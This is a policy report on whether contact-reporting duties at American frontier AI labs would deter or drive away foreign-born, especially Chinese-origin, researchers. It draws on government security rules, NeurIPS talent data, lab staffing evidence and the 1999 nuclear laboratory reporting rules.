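# Effects of contact-reporting duties on recruiting and retaining foreign-born AI researchers

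## What a contact-reporting duty is and how it could affect hiring

A contact-reporting duty is an employer's rule that staff must tell a security office about certain contacts with outsiders. Governments impose such duties on people who handle state secrets. Some people now want frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, to do the same. The aim is for security officers to hear about an odd job offer, or a new friend who asks many questions, early enough to act.

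The main objection to a contact-reporting duty is that it could hurt recruitment and retention. Frontier labs employ many researchers born abroad, especially in China, and these researchers tend to have more foreign contacts to report. Critics fear that they would feel like suspects, that some would leave or never apply, and that competitors abroad would hire them.

The case for a duty rests on how easily research knowledge spreads. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research institute RAND, lists 44 ways an adversary could obtain the techniques behind AI models. A company can keep a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, on a guarded server, but someone can reveal a technique in a short conversation. Experts consulted for the study rated human spying as highly feasible for every class of adversary, including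 the weakest.

### What staff would have to report

Under an approach-based rule, staff report only suspicious approaches, such as a stranger asking for confidential details, whatever the stranger's nationality. A researcher would not have to report weekly phone calls to her parents in Wuhan. The US government has a rule of this kind for people with security clearances, who must report any "attempted elicitation, exploitation, blackmail, coercion, or enticement" aimed at classified information.

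A nationality-based rule would cover those phone calls, because it requires staff to report continuing contacts with nationals of listed countries even when nothing suspicious has happened. The nearest US example has no country list. People with security clearances must report continuing personal ties to any foreign national, including a British fiancé as well as a Chinese one. That rule is broader, but it doesn't single out any country, which may greatly affect how people react to it.

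Other employers ask staff to disclose foreign travel or affiliations. Physics Today's *US research enterprise seeks to retain leadership while upping security* (2025) describes the annual forms at many American research institutions, on which scientists list their collaborators and those collaborators' affiliations, past and planned trips, gifts, and funding sources. Researchers often make honest mistakes on these forms. Michael Shannon, a former government investigator who now works for a company that assesses security risks, estimated that 95% of US-funded researchers have international connections and that 75–80% of those have failed to report something. He put the deliberate omissions at 3–5%.

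The form of a duty also determines which contacts it covers. In October 2026 federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at OpenAI, who has been charged with but not convicted of hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. According to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), Alfozan was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit him for a new AI venture. A rule that listed only China, Russia, Iran and North Korea would not have covered that contact. An approach-based rule would have covered it only if the lab counted a job offer as suspicious, and AI engineers get a lot of job offers. Any duty also depends on the employee filing the report, which someone planning to plant a recorder presumably won't do. A duty is better suited to an honest employee whom someone is gradually trying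 to win over. With a willing spy, it mainly gives the employer grounds for dismissal once a hidden contact is discovered.

### Where such duties already exist

The fullest working example of a contact-reporting duty is *Security Executive Agent Directive 3*, in force since June 2017. It applies to everyone who has access to classified information or holds a government post designated as sensitive, including contractors, consultants and grantees. The *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020) added the same reporting requirements to the government's regulations for private contractors, so private companies already impose these duties, though only on their cleared staff.

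Covered people must report contact with any known or suspected foreign intelligence service. They must also report continuing ties to foreign nationals that involve "bonds of affection, personal obligation, or intimate contact", and any contact in which they exchange personal information with a foreign national. Casual public contact is exempt. "Foreign national" means anyone who is not a US citizen or national, so a spouse with a green card counts. Covered people report the person's name, citizenship and occupation, the nature of the relationship, and how long and how often the two have been in touch. They must update the report only if the relationship changes significantly.

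Clearance holders must submit an itinerary for private trips abroad and usually need approval in advance. Those with Top Secret access must also report foreign bank accounts, foreign property, voting in foreign elections, marriages, and any foreign roommate who stays more than 30 days. Staff must also report colleagues who, for instance, show unexplained wealth or refuse to follow security rules. Anyone who fails to report can lose their clearance, and often their job as a result.

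Agencies may ask for more than this. Sandia National Laboratories is one of the US nuclear weapons laboratories, and its *DOE and SNL Reporting Requirements of Security Interest* (2025) lists fifteen items on foreign interactions and activities alone, all of which staff report through a dedicated app.

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence defends the burden on practical grounds in *Security Executive Agent Directive (SEAD) 3*, a briefing on the rules. It argues that a prompt report brings help before a situation escalates. After several espionage cases, it adds, co-workers recalled noticing odd behavior but had not known how or to whom to report it. It also reminds staff that foreign intelligence services often operate from friendly countries, which is an argument against limiting the duty to contacts from a short list of hostile ones.

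The directive shows that an employer can run such a duty at scale, but it is much weaker evidence of how the duty would affect recruitment at an AI lab. Security clearances go only to US citizens, with narrow exceptions, so the directive covers few researchers on work visas, the group at the center of the objection. The people it does cover also chose to work with government secrets, knowing the obligations that came with the job.

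People in the AI debate also point to section 126.18 of the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, the US rules on arms exports. It applies when a foreign company has received unclassified American defense items or technical data and wants to let employees who hold another country's nationality work with them. Under eCFR's *Exemptions regarding intra-company, intra-organization, and intra-governmental transfers to employees*, the company needs no separate American approval if those employees hold a security clearance from the host government. Otherwise, it can have them sign a non-disclosure agreement and screen them for "substantive contacts" with restricted countries. Such contacts include regular travel to one of these countries, continuing contact with its nationals, business relationships, a residence there, or a salary from there. The company must keep its screening records for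 five years and show them to American officials on request.

Under section 126.18, nationality alone does not disqualify anyone, but substantive contacts with people from the most restricted countries, including China, create a presumption of risk. Akin Gump's *New ITAR Exemption for Dual and Third Country National Employees* (2011) explained that the State Department wanted to stop forcing foreign companies to collect data on nationality and birthplace, partly because doing so conflicted with their own privacy and labor laws. Screening by contacts was supposed to be less discriminatory, but for someone whose whole family lives in a restricted country, it can differ little from screening by nationality. Section 126.18 provides for screening by the employer. It does not impose a continuing duty on employees to report contacts, and it does not govern how American labs treat their own staff.

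### Vetting, licenses and bans

Public debate often runs contact reporting together with three other measures, and evidence about one of them then gets used against another.

Vetting is a background check that an employer or a government makes before or during someone's access to sensitive work. An investigator asks the questions, and the check can lead to a refusal. Under a contact-reporting duty, employees supply the information themselves for as long as they hold the job, and a report does not by itself exclude anyone. Different laws can also apply. *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, a July 2026 Just Security article by Joe Khawam and Tim Schnabel, describes a California statute under which an employer who orders an outside investigation of a candidate must disclose its scope and let the candidate request a copy. An employee's report to the company's own security office would not obviously trigger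 those requirements.

A license requirement depends on the employee's legal status. US export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign person inside the country as an export to that person's home country. A foreign person is anyone who is not a citizen, permanent resident, or protected refugee or asylee. Unless an exception applies, the employer must apply for a license for each such employee and keep the employee away from the controlled work in the meantime. The license requirement and a contact-reporting duty therefore cover different people. A naturalized American born in China needs no license, but a reporting duty based on her contacts' nationality would cover her phone calls to family there. A license might be needed for a Chinese citizen on a visa even if he has no contact with anyone at home and so has nothing to report.

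A 2024 law bars citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea who lack US resident status from working at the nuclear weapons laboratories. Physics Today reported that around 60 non-citizens, most of them Chinese, lost access to the campus of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in February 2025 and now work in an off-site building. One of them, a physicist who had worked at Livermore for several years, was looking for either a solution there or another job in the US. This account describes the effect of a ban, which keeps people out, so it would be a mistake to use it to predict the effect of a reporting duty.

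Still, one measure can lead to another. In June 2026, a license requirement led Anthropic to bar its own foreign-person staff from two models. Under Directive 3, the agency analyzes each report and may act on it, so a report also provides information for vetting. An employee could reasonably worry that filing a report now will lead to a loss of access later. How much a duty deters people may depend more on what they believe happens to their reports than on the reporting itself.

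### What the labs have made public

No frontier lab is known to have published a contact-reporting duty, but a lab may well have one in an internal handbook.

The labs do describe many other security measures. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) relays Anthropic's account of strict personnel vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring. OpenAI has hired from the CIA and put turnstiles and "tented spaces" in its offices. In the filing ahead of its stock market listing, Anthropic warns that state-backed actors could pressure staff after they join, which is the situation a contact-reporting duty is meant to address. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) reports that Anthropic had hired 33 people for counterintelligence work in 2026 by mid-November, compared with 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024. The Korea Daily's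 *Silicon Valley* (2026) describes briefings at OpenAI that draw on old Russian attempts to entrap American diplomats through sex.

Some informal approach-based rule is likely at OpenAI, and probably elsewhere, because it would make little sense to teach staff to recognize a honeypot without telling them whom to call. A nationality-based rule would be a much bigger step. Pressure for one might come from efforts to protect against the most capable states. In the RAND study, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues concluded that such protection could require vetting to government standards and limits on researchers' travel and communication. In the US government, people vetted to that standard are also subject to Directive 3.

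### How a duty could change who works at a lab

Some candidates would never apply. This loss is the hardest to detect because a lab has no record of people who didn't apply. Others would interview, learn about the duty, and turn down the offer. A lab could count those refusals, although candidates seldom give their real reasons. Researchers already on staff could leave, which would lower the stay rate, the share of a group of foreign-born researchers who still work in the country after a given time.

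In the remaining route, people stay but cut their ties abroad, so headcount doesn't change. Physicists and other scientists described similar behavior to Physics Today. A professor originally from China no longer publishes with colleagues who list a Chinese affiliation, and has stopped collaborating with Chinese colleagues, often former students and postdocs. Another scientist, who is not Chinese, has stopped answering email from China for fear of being "flagged as a risk". Peter Littlewood, a former director of Argonne National Laboratory, recalled that energy officials never told him not to visit China, but they asked more and more questions until he understood that he was being discouraged from going. These are anecdotes, and the scientists faced grant conditions as well as disclosure forms, so nobody can say how much the forms contributed. But they are a fair picture of a chilling effect,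 in which people give up lawful activity because they fear how others will treat it. A lab's security office might welcome some of this, but its recruiters might not if they hope to hire those same former students.

A direct test would be easy to design. It would compare offer acceptances and departures among foreign-born and American-born researchers at two similar labs, before and after one of them introduces a duty. There is no known comparison of this kind, or any other direct measurement of how a contact-reporting duty affects hiring at an AI lab.

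### The argument in five premises

Without a direct measurement, the claim that a duty would drive researchers away has to stand on its parts:

1. Frontier labs depend on foreign-born researchers.
2. These researchers would read a contact-reporting duty as suspicion of them.
3. People who feel under suspicion leave, or stay away.
4. The effect is large enough to notice beside pay and visas.
5. Those who leave strengthen competitors abroad.

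Premises 1 to 4 together imply that a lab would lose people it needs. The stronger conclusion, that the duty would damage the lead it is meant to protect, also requires premise 5, so a reader can accept the first conclusion and reject the second.

The claim that the labs depend on foreign-born researchers would be confirmed by figures on where their researchers were born and trained, especially those close to the most sensitive work. The claim would be wrong if the foreign-born share were small or if the labs could easily replace those who left.

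The premise about suspicion is a different claim for each form of duty. The best evidence would come from showing researchers an approach-based rule and a nationality-based rule and asking what they think of each. If they resented only the nationality-based rule, the objection would apply only to that rule. In Just Security, Khawam and Schnabel warn that treating every foreign national as a presumptive risk would undercut America's advantage in AI, but they also recommend screening for substantive contacts in sensitive roles. They evidently think a security measure can consider foreign ties without causing people to leave, as long as it is matched to the sensitivity of the job.

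Surveys cannot settle whether suspicion makes people leave, because many people who resent a rule stay for years anyway. Premise 3 would be confirmed if departures rose, or arrivals fell, among researchers under suspicion compared with similar colleagues who were not. If those under suspicion became unhappier but stayed at the same rate, the premise would be false in the form the argument needs, although suspicion could still have damaged their ties abroad.

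Premise 4 concerns the size of the effect, which could be real but too small to matter if visa refusals or rivals' pay offers decide most cases. Evidence for the premise would be candidates choosing a lab without a reporting duty over one with it when pay is similar and visa prospects are the same. Evidence against it would be departures that closely follow changes in pay and immigration rules but change little when security rules change.

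Testing premise 5 requires finding out where researchers go when they leave. The premise holds if they move to labs in China, but mostly fails if they move to another American company or a university, however much the first lab has lost. Where they go depends largely on how many labs adopt the duty. A researcher who dislikes the rule at one lab can move to another that doesn't have it, but if every American frontier lab has the same rule, avoiding it means either giving up work at a frontier lab or leaving the country.

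## How many researchers at American AI labs come from abroad

About two-thirds of the leading AI researchers who work in the United States earned their first degree in another country, and more than a third earned it in China. These figures cover people who wrote conference papers, many of whom work at universities. No frontier lab seems to have published the birthplaces or nationalities of its own researchers, so any test of the first premise, that the labs depend on foreign-born researchers, has to start from the conference figures and then consider how closely the labs' researchers resemble the people in that sample.

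### How the talent studies work

Nearly all the counts use the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), the largest and most prestigious in the field. The method comes from MacroPolo, a Paulson Institute think tank that closed in 2025. Analysts sample authors whose papers NeurIPS accepted. The conference accepted about a fifth of submissions in 2019 and a quarter in 2025. Analysts treat the country where each author earned a first degree as the author's origin, and they also record the country where the author now works or studies.

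The studies use the country of a researcher's first degree as a proxy for birthplace, because researchers list their degrees in public and seldom list their birthplaces. The proxy works well enough for large groups, since most people go to university in the country where they grew up, but it misclassifies some individuals. For example, it counts a woman from Shanghai who went to college in Michigan as American, and a US citizen who graduated from Tsinghua University in Beijing twenty years ago as Chinese-origin. Miscounting foreign-born people as American is probably the more common error, because American universities enroll many foreign undergraduates and few Americans take a first degree abroad, so the true foreign-born share is probably higher than the studies suggest.

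A researcher's first degree also doesn't indicate whom they keep in touch with, so the studies can't show how many would have contacts to report.

The think tank MacroPolo studied 675 authors from the 2019 conference and repeated the study for 2022. Two teams have since applied its method to the 2025 conference. The Economist's *China is winning the AI talent race* (March 2026) sampled 600 papers at random, with almost 4,000 authors. Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (September 2026), by Damien Ma and Binyi Yang, covered about 40% of the 25,677 authors on that year's 5,823 accepted papers. The News International's *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (2026) gives the size of that sample as 10,280 people.

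AI tools made the larger sample manageable, and people checked the results. Stan (2026) explains in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* that the career data came from OpenReview, the platform that handles NeurIPS submissions, where authors enter their own histories. Some authors may leave their histories incomplete or out of date, which a larger sample wouldn't fix, and it is unclear whether Chinese and American authors do so equally often.

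The 2019 figures in the table come from *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang 2025), a follow-up study that reused the original data.

| Conference year | Source | Authors sampled | First degree from China | At US institutions | At Chinese institutions | Chinese-origin authors who are in China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Sheehan and Zhuang | 675 | 29% | 59% | 11% | 37% |
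| 2022 | Carnegie Endowment | far fewer than in 2025 | 46% | 46% | 27% | 57% |
| 2025 | Carnegie Endowment | 10,280 | 57% | 34% | 41% | 69% |
| 2025 | The Economist | almost 4,000 | about 50% | 32% | 37% | 68% |

Two teams sampled authors from the 2025 conference separately, and their figures for where those authors work differ by no more than four percentage points. Their figures for origin differ more, with about 50% of authors in one sample and 57% in the other having earned their first degree in China. In both samples, only 12% or 13% had earned it in the United States.

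The size of the fall in the American share since 2022 is less certain. The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* reports Carnegie figures in which the share working in the United States fell from 46.4% to 34.2%, while the share in China rose from 27.1% to 40.6%. But Sheehan and Zhuang, also at Carnegie, put the 2022 shares at 42% and 28%. From that baseline, the American share fell by about eight points instead of twelve. Because the conference has grown, American institutions could employ more NeurIPS authors than in 2022 even with a smaller share.

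### Where authors at American institutions come from

The makeup of the American group matters more for judging dependence on foreign-born researchers than China's overtaking the United States as a workplace, which got most of the news coverage.

In 2019, according to Sheehan and Zhuang, 31% of the sampled authors at American institutions had earned their first degree in the United States, 27% in China, 11% in India and 11% in Europe. By 2022 the Chinese share had reached 38%, according to Paulson Institute figures cited by KrASIA, a business news site. The Economist put the Chinese share at roughly 35% in 2025, about the same as the American share, which leaves around 30% for the rest of the world.

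The Carnegie study reports that the Chinese share among authors in the United States rose by four percentage points between 2022 and 2025, but it doesn't give the share itself. If Ma and Yang started from the 38% that the Paulson Institute published, the share would have been about 42% in 2025. But their other figures for 2022 differ from the older ones, so they may have used a different starting figure. A range of 35% to 42% seems fair.

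Other Carnegie figures provide a check on the American share. Of all the authors sampled, 13% had an American first degree, and 89% of those work in the United States. That is between 11% and 12% of the whole sample. Everyone working in the United States makes up 34% of the sample, so about a third of the authors working there have an American first degree. The Economist found almost exactly the same share with a different sample, and this share is the basis for saying that two-thirds come from abroad.

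The Chinese share of researchers in America rose even though more Chinese graduates stayed at home, because China produced far more researchers. In 2022, Chinese-origin authors working outside China were about 20% of everyone at the conference (43% of the 46% with Chinese first degrees). In 2025 they were about 18% (31% of 57%). That share fell only slightly, while the American share of the conference fell by about a quarter. American institutions therefore rely more on Chinese-origin researchers, even though they now get a smaller portion of China's graduates.

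Very few American researchers move to China. The Carnegie study found 30 Chinese-origin researchers in the United States for every American-origin researcher in China, down from 46 in 2022.

### What is known about the labs themselves

NeurIPS authors are an imperfect guide to who works at OpenAI or Anthropic. Frontier labs keep much of their best work secret, so their staff publish less than university researchers do. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that companies produced over 90% of notable AI models in 2025, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose basic details, such as the size of the training data, for several of their largest models. A researcher who spends two years on such a model may have no conference paper from that work. Google ranked first among employers of NeurIPS authors in 2022, and Peking University ranked first in 2025. Google publishing less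 could explain part of that change, even if no researchers left.

The Economist also points to a bias in the Chinese figures, because scientists at Chinese universities often need papers at top conferences to win promotion. This makes the comparison between countries less reliable. It affects estimates of who works in America less, because those compare authors at American institutions with one another.

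Students are a bigger problem for those estimates. About 30% of AI researchers in the West are students, according to figures from the data firm Digital Science cited by The Economist, and many PhD students in American computer science departments come from abroad. Some of these students will never work at a frontier lab, so the conference figures could overstate the foreign-born share there. The figures could also understate it if labs hire the strongest graduates and those graduates come disproportionately from China.

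The most direct evidence comes from Meta. When Mark Zuckerberg announced the company's superintelligence lab in June 2025, his memo named 11 new researchers. *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research*, a New York Times story by Metz and Tan, reports that all 11 were immigrants educated in other countries and that seven were born in China. This count uses birthplace itself rather than a proxy. But 11 star recruits are a tiny group, and Zuckerberg chose them for a very unusual hiring campaign.

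The next month, a social media user posted a longer list naming 44 supposed members of the team and said that an anonymous employee had supplied the names, NDTV reported. Half were from China and 75% were first-generation immigrants, according to Neowin's *Meta's Superintelligence team staffed by 50% Chinese talent, 40% ex-OpenAI*. It is unclear whether "from China" referred to birth, citizenship or education. Meta had not confirmed the pay figures that came with the list. The 11 researchers in the memo are probably among the 44, so the list and the memo should not count as independent findings.

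Still, the list gives some indication of the makeup of other labs, because Meta had hired most of the team from them. About 40% came from OpenAI, 20% from Google DeepMind and 15% from Scale AI, a data company in which Meta had just bought a large stake. If half of a team recruited mainly from Meta's rivals came from China, those rivals must have had a fair number of Chinese researchers too. That doesn't necessarily mean half of OpenAI's researchers are Chinese, since Meta may have recruited through Chinese-speaking networks. Three people familiar with Meta's AI teams told Metz and Tan that new hires are jokingly told they should know Mandarin as well as the company's in-house programming language.

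OpenAI's credits give a much lower number. The Economist looked up 483 people credited for work on GPT-5, the company's 2025 model, and found that 15% had at least one degree from a Chinese institution. The list includes marketing, design and leadership staff, who are less likely to have studied in China, so the share among researchers is presumably higher. If, for example, half of the 483 were researchers and they held all the Chinese degrees, the share among them would be 30%. The count also leaves out people who grew up in China but took all their degrees elsewhere.

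OpenAI employees have described its workforce only in general terms. In April 2026 Katrina Mulligan, a senior member of the company's national security team, estimated that a significant number of its employees were not US citizens and that some were Chinese nationals. She added that only half of the world's top 300 AI researchers were American, according to a Washington Post story quoted in Slashdot's *Saudi OpenAI Employee's Arrest Revives Fears US Tech Companies Are Hiring Spies* (2026). Mulligan was arguing for a faster route to citizenship for foreign hires, so she had a reason to stress how many there are.

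Her 50% may be consistent with the finding that only 13% of NeurIPS authors have an American first degree, because 300 people are a far more select group than 10,000. If she counted by citizenship, the Americans in her count also include naturalized immigrants.

No comparable count exists for Anthropic, though two documents suggest that foreign-born staff matter there. In March 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, wrote in court papers that one of the government's concerns about the company was its reliance on staff with ties to China. Seven months later Anthropic warned investors that stricter immigration policy could make it harder to recruit and keep qualified people (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Trump's immigration policy is so harmful to talent that Anthropic mentioned it*). Neither document is strong evidence on its own. The Pentagon was in a legal fight with Anthropic,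 and companies going public list every risk they can identify. This filing also mentions that the government could nationalize Anthropic's technology.

Visa data are more reliable, but they don't separate AI researchers from other staff. Metz and Tan report that in 2025 Meta received approvals across the whole company for about 6,300 H-1B visas, the main US work visa for skilled staff. Only Amazon received more.

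The lab figures range from 15% of a mixed list of OpenAI staff who have a Chinese degree to about half of one Meta team who are from China. The conference range of 35% to 42% falls between them and is a reasonable guess for the share of research staff from China at a typical American frontier lab, with a wide margin of error. The conference data suggest that about two-thirds of researchers are foreign-born, counting all countries, and the Meta list suggests three-quarters.

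The labs could replace these guesses with facts, because an employer has to know which of its staff are foreign persons to comply with export rules. Anthropic must have had such a list in June 2026, when it barred those employees from two of its models. Publishing the number of foreign persons would help, although it would leave out foreign-born staff with green cards or US citizenship. The Hoover Institution's *The 2026 US Talent Report* (2026) calls scientific and technical talent one of the "least systematically measured" parts of the competition with China, and the staff of frontier labs are an example.

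### Why few leave while fewer arrive

Most Chinese-origin researchers who were already in the United States have stayed. The 2019 sample contained 100 of them, and Sheehan and Zhuang found that six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and three had gone to other countries. With only 100 people, chance alone could put the true stay rate anywhere from about 79% to 92%, which is high even at the low end. Historically, around 90% of Chinese students who came to the United States for a PhD remained long term, which is close to the rate in this sample.

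These six years included the pandemic, long visa delays and several failed prosecutions of Chinese scientists, so the result is evidence against any simple claim that an unfriendly climate drives established AI researchers out. It is weaker evidence about frontier labs. Of the 87 who stayed, 41 work for American companies, 40 are professors, and the rest are finishing doctorates or hold postdoctoral positions. Over half of those in companies work for one of the seven largest technology firms, which include Apple and Tesla as well as Google and Meta.

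The evidence on arrivals is more worrying for the United States. Among NeurIPS authors with a Chinese first degree, the share at institutions in China rose from 37% in 2019 to nearly 70% in 2025. Three-fifths of them now go on to further study in China, so many never enter the American universities from which the labs recruit. A study from the Hoover Institution and Stanford found that China now produces researchers who work on its most advanced models without ever having trained, worked or published abroad (summarized in Hsiao, 2026, *US chases AI talent abroad as China strengthens its homegrown pipeline*).

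Stanford's AI Index reports that moves to the United States by AI researchers and developers have dropped 89% since 2017, and 80% in the last year alone. Its mobility data, however, show net flow, which is arrivals minus departures. Net flow into the United States peaked at 324.6 in 2022 and was down to 26.0 in 2025. These figures are 12-month rolling averages, presumably of people per month. Net flow can fall because fewer people arrive, more people leave, or both, so the chart alone cannot confirm the 89% and 80% drops in arrivals.

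The Index may also miss many researchers who move from China to the United States, because Zeki, the company that supplied its figures, identifies AI talent outside China. The decline may therefore be mostly among Indians, Canadians and Europeans. If so, it supports the view that America is attracting fewer foreign researchers in general, but it is weak evidence about researchers from China, whom a rule aimed at contacts there would affect most.

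The Carnegie study reports a net gain of 2,145 researchers for the United States in 2025 and a net loss of 1,729 for China. These totals match the difference between the number of sampled authors who work in each country and the number who took their first degree there. They therefore reflect moves over whole careers, some of them decades old, rather than migration in 2025 alone, and don't contradict the Index's finding of a weak 2025.

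A high stay rate is compatible with falling arrivals because the stay rate covers researchers already in the country, while arrivals depend on the choices of people still abroad. Suppose American labs employ 1,000 Chinese-origin researchers, lose 2% of them a year and hire 100 more from abroad. The group grows by 80 in the first year. If arrivals then fall by 80%, to 20, the group stops growing, even though its members are as likely to stay as before. The assumed loss rate is close to the real one, since losing 13 of 100 people over six years is a little over 2% a year.

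Recent graduates fall between these two groups, and they seem easier to lose than established staff. The Economist found that among Chinese NeurIPS authors with a graduate degree from abroad, the share who had returned to China rose from 12% in 2019 to 28% in 2025. These figures include degrees from all foreign countries, so they don't directly measure departures from America. A survey of physicists by the American Institute of Physics (AIP) also suggests that recent graduates are leaving. It found that 29% of non-citizens who earned physics PhDs in the United States in 2025 left the country soon after graduating.

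Older studies give higher stay rates for new graduates. In 2019, CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, found that 80% of international AI graduates stayed in the United States after finishing their degrees. The Association of American Universities (AAU) cites data showing that 73% of science and engineering graduates on temporary visas (32,650 of 44,450) who finished between 2017 and 2019 were still in the country in 2023. The studies cover different fields and lengths of time, so they don't form a trend. But all three rates for new graduates are below the 87% for established researchers.

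This suggests that most of the damage from a contact-reporting duty would be to a lab's recruiting, not through resignations. Researchers with jobs, mortgages and children in American schools have already put up with a lot without leaving. Those finishing a doctorate have far less to give up, and they increasingly have good offers in both countries.

### Whether the labs could replace them

A large foreign-born share does not by itself prove that a lab depends on researchers from abroad, because equally good Americans might be available to replace them.

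The United States as a whole has too few AI researchers with American first degrees to replace those who took their first degrees abroad. Only 13% of authors in the Carnegie sample had an American first degree, and nearly nine in ten of those already work in the United States. If the rest returned, American institutions would gain about 1.4% of the conference's authors, while the foreign-educated authors who now work in the United States make up about 23%. Training more Americans would help eventually, but getting from a first degree to a PhD takes most of a decade.

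Other countries could supply some replacements, but none comes close to China in numbers. India's share of top researchers has dropped by two percentage points since 2022, according to the Carnegie study, and the share of Indian talent working in the United States has also fallen. South Korea has become a stronger source but keeps 77% of its own graduates.

The companies agree that replacements are scarce. In a 2023 letter to the US government, which Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes, Anthropic said that a "domestic shortage of qualified STEM workers" and limits on H-1B visas made it harder to hire AI experts. A company asking for more visas has an interest in describing a shortage, but the conference figures also suggest one.

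A single lab could replace lost researchers much more easily than the country as a whole could. Frontier labs employ only a small part of the world's AI researchers and pay far more than universities, so a lab that lost 20 Chinese-origin researchers could probably hire 20 good replacements from universities and rival companies within a year. It would still lose time and whatever the 20 knew about its unpublished methods. The Meta list shows how quickly a rich company can assemble a team this way. But poaching only moves the shortage to another employer, and it would work less well if several labs lost people at once.

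## When a reporting rule is read as suspicion

A contact-reporting duty would drive researchers from abroad away from American labs only if they took it as a sign of distrust. No known study has shown AI researchers such a rule and asked how they interpret it. The nearest case is the three US nuclear weapons laboratories: Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. In 1999 the Department of Energy, which oversees them, introduced new contact-reporting rules and lie-detector tests while investigators suspected a Taiwan-born scientist at Los Alamos of spying for China. Records from those years are fairly clear about what the scientists resented, but much less clear about how much the reporting rules contributed to that resentment, because the criminal case came at almost the same time.

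### What makes a rule look like distrust

Whether a reporting rule is read as suspicion depends largely on whom it names. In July 1999 the energy secretary sent the laboratories new rules on foreign visitors with a covering memo. Richardson (1999), in *Unclassified Foreign Visits and Assignments*, called it unacceptable that Asian Pacific Americans were finding their loyalty questioned, and stressed that "foreign national" did not include any US citizen, whatever their heritage. This could reassure naturalized citizens, but their relatives who were not US citizens still counted as foreign nationals. The attached rules also treated noncitizen employees differently depending on their nationality. An employee from a "sensitive" country, such as China or Russia, could not host a visitor from one of those countries, though a Canadian colleague could. Green-card holders counted as foreign. By contrast,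 the National Academies' *Balancing Scientific Openness and National Security Controls at the Nuclear Weapons Laboratories* (1999) held that neither permanent residents nor foreign-born citizens should count as foreign nationals.

Staff also care who reads their reports. At the laboratories, reports went to counterintelligence officers. The Department of Energy told staff that these officers worked under the attorney general's guidelines, reviewed their files every year, and could share information with the intelligence agencies. An AI company has no such guidelines to follow, so its staff would have to trust what it tells them about how long it keeps a report and whether their manager or the FBI sees it.

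Employees may also stop reporting security problems if they are punished for honest mistakes. In 2000, two hard drives of nuclear weapons data went missing at Los Alamos and turned up behind a photocopier. Baker and Hamilton (2000), a former senator and a former congressman, reviewed the affair in *Science and Security in the Service of the Nation*. They quoted one employee who recalled that officials had encouraged people to report more security violations a few years earlier, but that after reports shot up, "they started coming after us". Another employee had been willing to work with the security office a year before but now would not talk to anybody. Baker and Hamilton concluded that people who fear prison stop volunteering information, and they recommended ending the "zero tolerance" policy on security lapses.

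Those employees were talking about lapses such as mislaid documents, not about foreign friends. But a contact-reporting duty relies even more on volunteered information, because a security office can find a missing hard drive on its own but usually can't learn of a friendship unless the employee reports it. Chinese-origin scientists have another reason to worry about mistakes on forms, because prosecutors later brought criminal cases over incomplete disclosures.

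### An invented example of the uneven load

The following example is invented, including its numbers. Mei grew up in Shanghai, earned her doctorate in California and is now a US citizen. Dan grew up in Ohio. They do the same job at the same lab, which has a reporting rule based on nationality. Staff must report each continuing contact with a Chinese citizen once, file an update when something important changes, and report any trip to China.

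Mei keeps in touch with eight relatives in China, two former co-authors and twelve former classmates, three of whom now have green cards, so she files 22 reports in her first month. During the year she gets to know three more Chinese researchers well enough to report them. She also files five updates, two about relatives and three about classmates who are still on visas or in China, and reports one trip home for the New Year, which brings her total to 31. Dan reports a former labmate from Beijing, who has a green card, and a neighbor on a student visa. He files one update when the labmate changes jobs, for a total of three.

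Under an approach-based rule, Dan and Mei would report only suspicious approaches, such as supposed recruiters asking about unpublished training methods. Dan might have two of these to report and Mei three.

| Rule | Mei's reports in the first year | Dan's reports in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| Nationality-based, covering China | 31 | 3 |
| The same, with relatives and green-card holders exempt | 18 | 1 |
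| All foreign nationals and all foreign trips | 35 | 9 |
| Approach-based | 3 | 2 |

The third rule has the same wording for everyone and mentions no country. It adds four reports for Mei, who has four friends from elsewhere, and six for Dan, who has five such friends and takes a vacation in Italy. Mei still files almost four times as many reports as Dan. Exempting relatives and green-card holders cuts her reports by about 40% but doesn't reduce the ratio of her reports to his.

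The paperwork is bearable. At 15 minutes a report, Mei would spend just under eight hours on it in the first year, and in later years she would file about nine reports for every one of Dan's. She may be more bothered by having to give a security office the names and jobs of her family and friends.

Mei is also much more likely to break the rule by accident. If she and Dan are equally careful and each forgets one report in twenty, Mei has about an 80% chance of missing at least one of her 31 reports, while Dan has a 14% chance of missing at least one of his three. A security office that treats a missed report as a warning sign would flag people like Mei almost six times as often as people like Dan, without anyone intending to discriminate. Under the approach-based rule, the chances are 14% for Mei and 10% for Dan.

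The size of the difference depends on the invented numbers, and a Shanghai-born researcher who has lost touch with home would have little to report. But almost any rule that counts foreign relationships will fall mainly on immigrants, because people tend to have most of their relatives and old friends in the country where they grew up.

### The rules at the nuclear laboratories after 1999

Los Alamos fired the scientist, Wen Ho Lee, in March 1999, amid press reports that he had passed nuclear secrets to China. In December the government charged him with 59 counts of mishandling classified data, though never with espionage, and held him in solitary confinement for nine months. He then pleaded guilty to one count, and the government dropped the rest.

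The contact-reporting rule came between the firing and the arrest. In a July 1999 notice, Richardson told the laboratories to refer any "close and continuing contact" with visitors and temporary staff from sensitive countries to counterintelligence officials. This included contact by email or away from work. A relationship counted as close if it involved affection or personal obligation, or if the two people spent private time together and discussed sensitive professional and personal matters.

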